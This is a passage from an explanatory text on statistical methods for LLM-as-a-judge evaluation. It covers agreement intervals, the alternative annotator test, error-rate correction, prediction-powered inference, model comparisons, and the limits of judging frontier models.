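| Labelled items | Agreement (90%) | Kappa (0.65) | Incorrect answers recognised (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
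| 100 | 84% to 96% | 0.44 to 0.85 | 39% to 81% |
| 500 | 87% to 93% | 0.56 to 0.74 | 50% to 70% |

With 100 labels, the judge's agreement could be anything from "moderate" to "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale. So 100 labels are enough to reject a bad judge but not to choose between two good ones. The last column is the least certain because only about 20 of the 100 answers are incorrect. Splitting 500 labels among five types of item leaves 100 for each, so the intervals for each type are as wide as those in the first row.

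A perfect score on a small sample is also weak evidence that a judge is accurate. A judge that agrees with people on all 30 items in a sample could still be wrong nearly 10% of the time.

### When a judge may replace a human annotator

A kappa of 0.65 doesn't settle whether a judge is good enough, since people may agree with each other more or less than that. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison with people into a test with a yes-or-no result. It needs at least three annotators and about 50 to 100 items. For labels in categories, it works like this:

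1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, find the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with the person left out.
2. Give the judge a point if its share is at least as high as the person's, and give the person a point if theirs is at least as high as the judge's. Both get a point for a tie.
3. Average the points over all items. The judge beats this annotator if its average is significantly higher than the annotator's average minus an allowance for the extra cost of human labels. The recommended allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
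4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge may replace a human annotator if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose the judge agrees better with the other annotators on 15 of 100 items, the person left out does so on 20, and they tie on 65. Ties count for both, so the judge averages 0.80 and the person 0.85. If the annotators are experts, the judge has to beat 0.65, and its lead of 0.15 is about 2.5 standard errors, so it wins. If they are crowd workers, it has to beat 0.75, and its lead of 0.05 is too small to count as a win.

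A judge can therefore pass while agreeing with the group slightly less well than the person it replaces, and the test is most lenient when the people are experts. This leniency makes sense if the alternative is no expert labels. For medical or legal decisions, a smaller allowance would be safer.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. The table shows how many of the eight text datasets each model passed with a plain prompt.

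| Judge | Weights | Datasets passed, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | proprietary | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | proprietary | 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | proprietary | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | proprietary | 3 |
| Llama 3.1, smallest version | open | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | open | 1 |

The proprietary models did better, but both open models were small, so the results are weak evidence about open weights in general, as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge. No model passed on summaries or MT-Bench, though GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro did pass on summaries when the prompt included four worked examples. The MT-Bench failures are harder to interpret because each pair had only about two labels. Leaving out one annotator left only one person to compare with, so even a good judge might have failed.

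The original test also requires the same group of people to label all the items, which is impractical when hundreds of users each contribute a few votes. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The judge passes if the replacement very probably raises disagreement, defined as 1 minus alpha, by less than 10%.

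They tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. When the judges reasoned before answering, they passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. Using each judge's best prompting method raised this to 95, but that somewhat overstates their performance because the best method was chosen on the same items. With their best methods, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets, while GPT-5.6 Terra and the open-weight Gemma 3 12B each passed on 8 of 17. They tested no open models with more than 14 billion parameters.

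About 100 items were often enough for a judge to pass. One of the image datasets has known correct answers, so Omar and colleagues could use it to check the test itself. Of nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. The test is unreliable when people barely agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.2 among people.

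### Correcting a score with the judge's error rates

A judge that does well on one of these tests can still give a wrong score. In the 1,000-answer example, people passed 80% of the answers and the judge passed 86%. Such errors can mislead even when agreement is high. Arawjo simulated biased judges scoring equally good systems and counted how often a standard statistical test found a difference. For grades on a five-point scale, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. For yes-or-no verdicts, they became less common as kappa rose, but at a kappa of 0.81 they could still occur 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. This is probably because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so the test is more likely to detect its bias as a significant difference.

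One correction, long used for medical screening tests, starts from two rates. The judge recognises a share q₁ of correct answers and a share q₀ of incorrect ones. It passes the correct answers it recognises and the incorrect answers it misses:

observed score = true score × q₁ + (1 − true score) × (1 − q₀)

Solving for the true score gives

corrected score = (observed score + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

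The judge in the example marked 97.5% of correct answers as correct and 60% of incorrect answers as incorrect. If it marks 86% of all answers as correct, the corrected share is (0.86 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.975 − 1) = 0.46 / 0.575, or 80%.

The judge's error changes with the quality of the system it scores. If another system's true score were 50%, this judge would report about 69%. Subtracting the same 6 points as before would give 63%, but the formula gives 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the formula because it remains valid when the test data contain a different share of correct answers from the labelled data, as long as the judge's two rates stay the same.

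The corrected score can be imprecise because dividing by 0.575 magnifies every error in the estimated rates. The divisor would be even smaller, close to zero, for a judge that was close to guessing. On Chatbot Arena votes, Lee, Zeng and colleagues found that none of seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, would give a more precise corrected score than averaging the human labels. GPT-4.1-mini did give a more precise score on an easier benchmark. A judge that recognises correct and incorrect answers equally well has to get at least 85% of each right before this method can be more precise than the labels alone, and then only for systems that score near 50%.

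With few labels, estimates of the judge's error rates can be far off. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) limit these rates to a range that is plausible given the labelled data and estimate them together with the score. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or by up to about 30% when they treated items on which the judge was more or less confident separately.

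### Adding the average difference between people and the judge

Prediction-powered inference skips the error rates and corrects the average directly:

estimate = judge's average on unlabelled items + average of (human score − judge's score) on labelled items

Suppose the judge passes 86% of 10,000 unlabelled answers. On another 100 answers, people pass 81 and the judge passes 88. The judge's pass rate is 7 points too high on that sample, so the corrected estimate is 86% − 7 points, or 79%. The method works for grades as well as yes-or-no verdicts, and it doesn't require knowing why the judge is wrong.

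Arawjo gives an example with synthetic data. A developer adds rules for plainer writing to a feedback tool, and a judge scores the feedback before and after on 60 transcripts. Because the judge favours long feedback and the new feedback is shorter, the judge finds no improvement (a change of −0.08 on a 25-point scale). Correcting the scores with 15 human-labelled transcripts gives an estimated gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32, against a true gain of 1.5. The judge's agreement with people on the labelled items was 0.83, which would have reassured most users.

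A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge's scores a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how useful they prove. If the judge is useless, the weight falls to about zero and the result is close to the plain average of the human labels. The table compares 95% margins of error for the running example, assuming a very large number of unlabelled answers.

| Method | 100 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
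| Average of human labels alone | ±7.8 points | ±3.5 points |
| Error-rate correction | ±8.9 points | ±4.0 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.9 points | ±2.6 points |

PPI++ is the better choice when the labelled items are a random sample of the same system's answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* also found it more precise than error-rate correction for yes-or-no verdicts.

That paper, published in 2026, describes a tradeoff between the imprecision of scores based only on human labels and the bias of scores based only on judge verdicts. Error-rate correction is more useful than prediction-powered inference when the labels come from an earlier batch with a different share of correct answers, because prediction-powered inference would apply the wrong average difference.

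Both versions of prediction-powered inference rely on random sampling. Labelling only the answers that look doubtful would distort the average difference. Some ranking systems use earlier votes to choose the next pair of models to compare, which also breaks the usual assumptions. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to that case.

### How many labels a better judge saves

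The gain from PPI++ depends on r, the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. With n labelled items and very many unlabelled ones, the result is as precise as

n / (1 − r²)

human labels would be without a judge. If there are only N items in total, r² is multiplied by (1 − n/N), which lowers the gain. The table shows what 100 labels are worth.

| Correlation r | Very many unlabelled items | 1,000 items in total |
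|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 133 | 129 |
| 0.66 (the running example) | 178 | 165 |
| 0.8 | 278 | 236 |
| 0.9 | 526 | 369 |

To match the precision of 278 human labels alone, a team needs about 208 human labels with a judge whose scores correlate with them at 0.5, but only 100 with a judge at 0.8. If labelling an item costs $5, the better judge saves $540, far more than the extra fees for 10,000 judgments with GPT-6.2 Sol instead of GPT-6 Luna. Even a small improvement in correlation could therefore justify the more expensive model. Grading more items with the same judge can't replace a better judge, because a judge with correlation r can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1 / (1 − r²).

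Arawjo recommends at least 30 labelled items per system and an r² of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. Below an r² of 0.2, the judge adds so little that a team might as well analyse the human labels alone.

### Comparing two models

Judge errors matter more in a comparison when they affect the two models unequally, as they often do. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on two MMLU-Pro subjects, where the correct answers are known. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

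| Subject | Judge | True lead | Uncorrected | Error-rate correction, shared labels | PPI++, labels for each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

In biology, both judges put the wrong model ahead by more than 11 points, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. In mathematics, both judges picked a clear winner when there was practically no difference between the models. Preference for a judge's own model family can't explain these errors, since the Gemma judge underrated the Gemma model.

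The judges were much better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for Qwen than for Gemma. The divisor in the error-rate formula, q₀ + q₁ − 1, measures this ability and is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. For Mistral Large in biology, it was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Using one set of error rates for both models therefore made the result worse than no correction. Using separate rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval for Mistral Large then ran from −64 to +53 points.

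PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead. Three of its four biology intervals missed the true value, including those from runs with twice as many labels. Fiedler therefore recommends calculating the measure for each model before trusting any correction. If it is close to zero for either model, the team needs a better judge or more human labels. If it differs clearly between the models, the two models can't share a set of labels.

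### Grading models that are better than the judge

People most want to evaluate the newest models, which may be better at the task than any available judge. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows how badly uncorrected verdicts can fail in that case. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 more, while model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. Marked against the judge's answers, A scores 95 because it shares 15 of the judge's mistakes. B is more accurate but scores only 85, because it shares only 5.

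Human labels can fix the ranking, but a judge then saves fewer labels than one might hope. For yes-or-no scores and judges that are right at least half the time, Dorner and colleagues proved that r² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers. In that case, no unbiased correction that treats the judge as a black box can make 100 labels worth more than 200 labels without the judge.

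To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are right 90% of the time. At best, the judge rejects all 10 incorrect answers but also 10 correct ones. Half of its rejections are then mistakes, r² is 0.44, and 100 labels give as precise an estimate as 180 would without the judge. If the judge instead accepted 5 incorrect answers and rejected 5 correct ones, r² would be 0.20 and the 100 labels would be equivalent to about 125.

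In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the possible gain stayed below a factor of two, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped, but Llama 3.1 405B still did not double the value of the labels when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Human labels therefore remain a large part of the cost of grading a new model. Measuring a true score of about 90% to within 2 points takes about 860 human labels without a judge, and at least 430 with a judge that is no more accurate than the model it grades, however cheap the judge's verdicts are.

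The limit is less strict when judging is easier than answering. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that makes half as many errors as the model it evaluates could make each label as useful as up to four labels without the judge. A reliable reference answer can give even a judge of modest ability that advantage.
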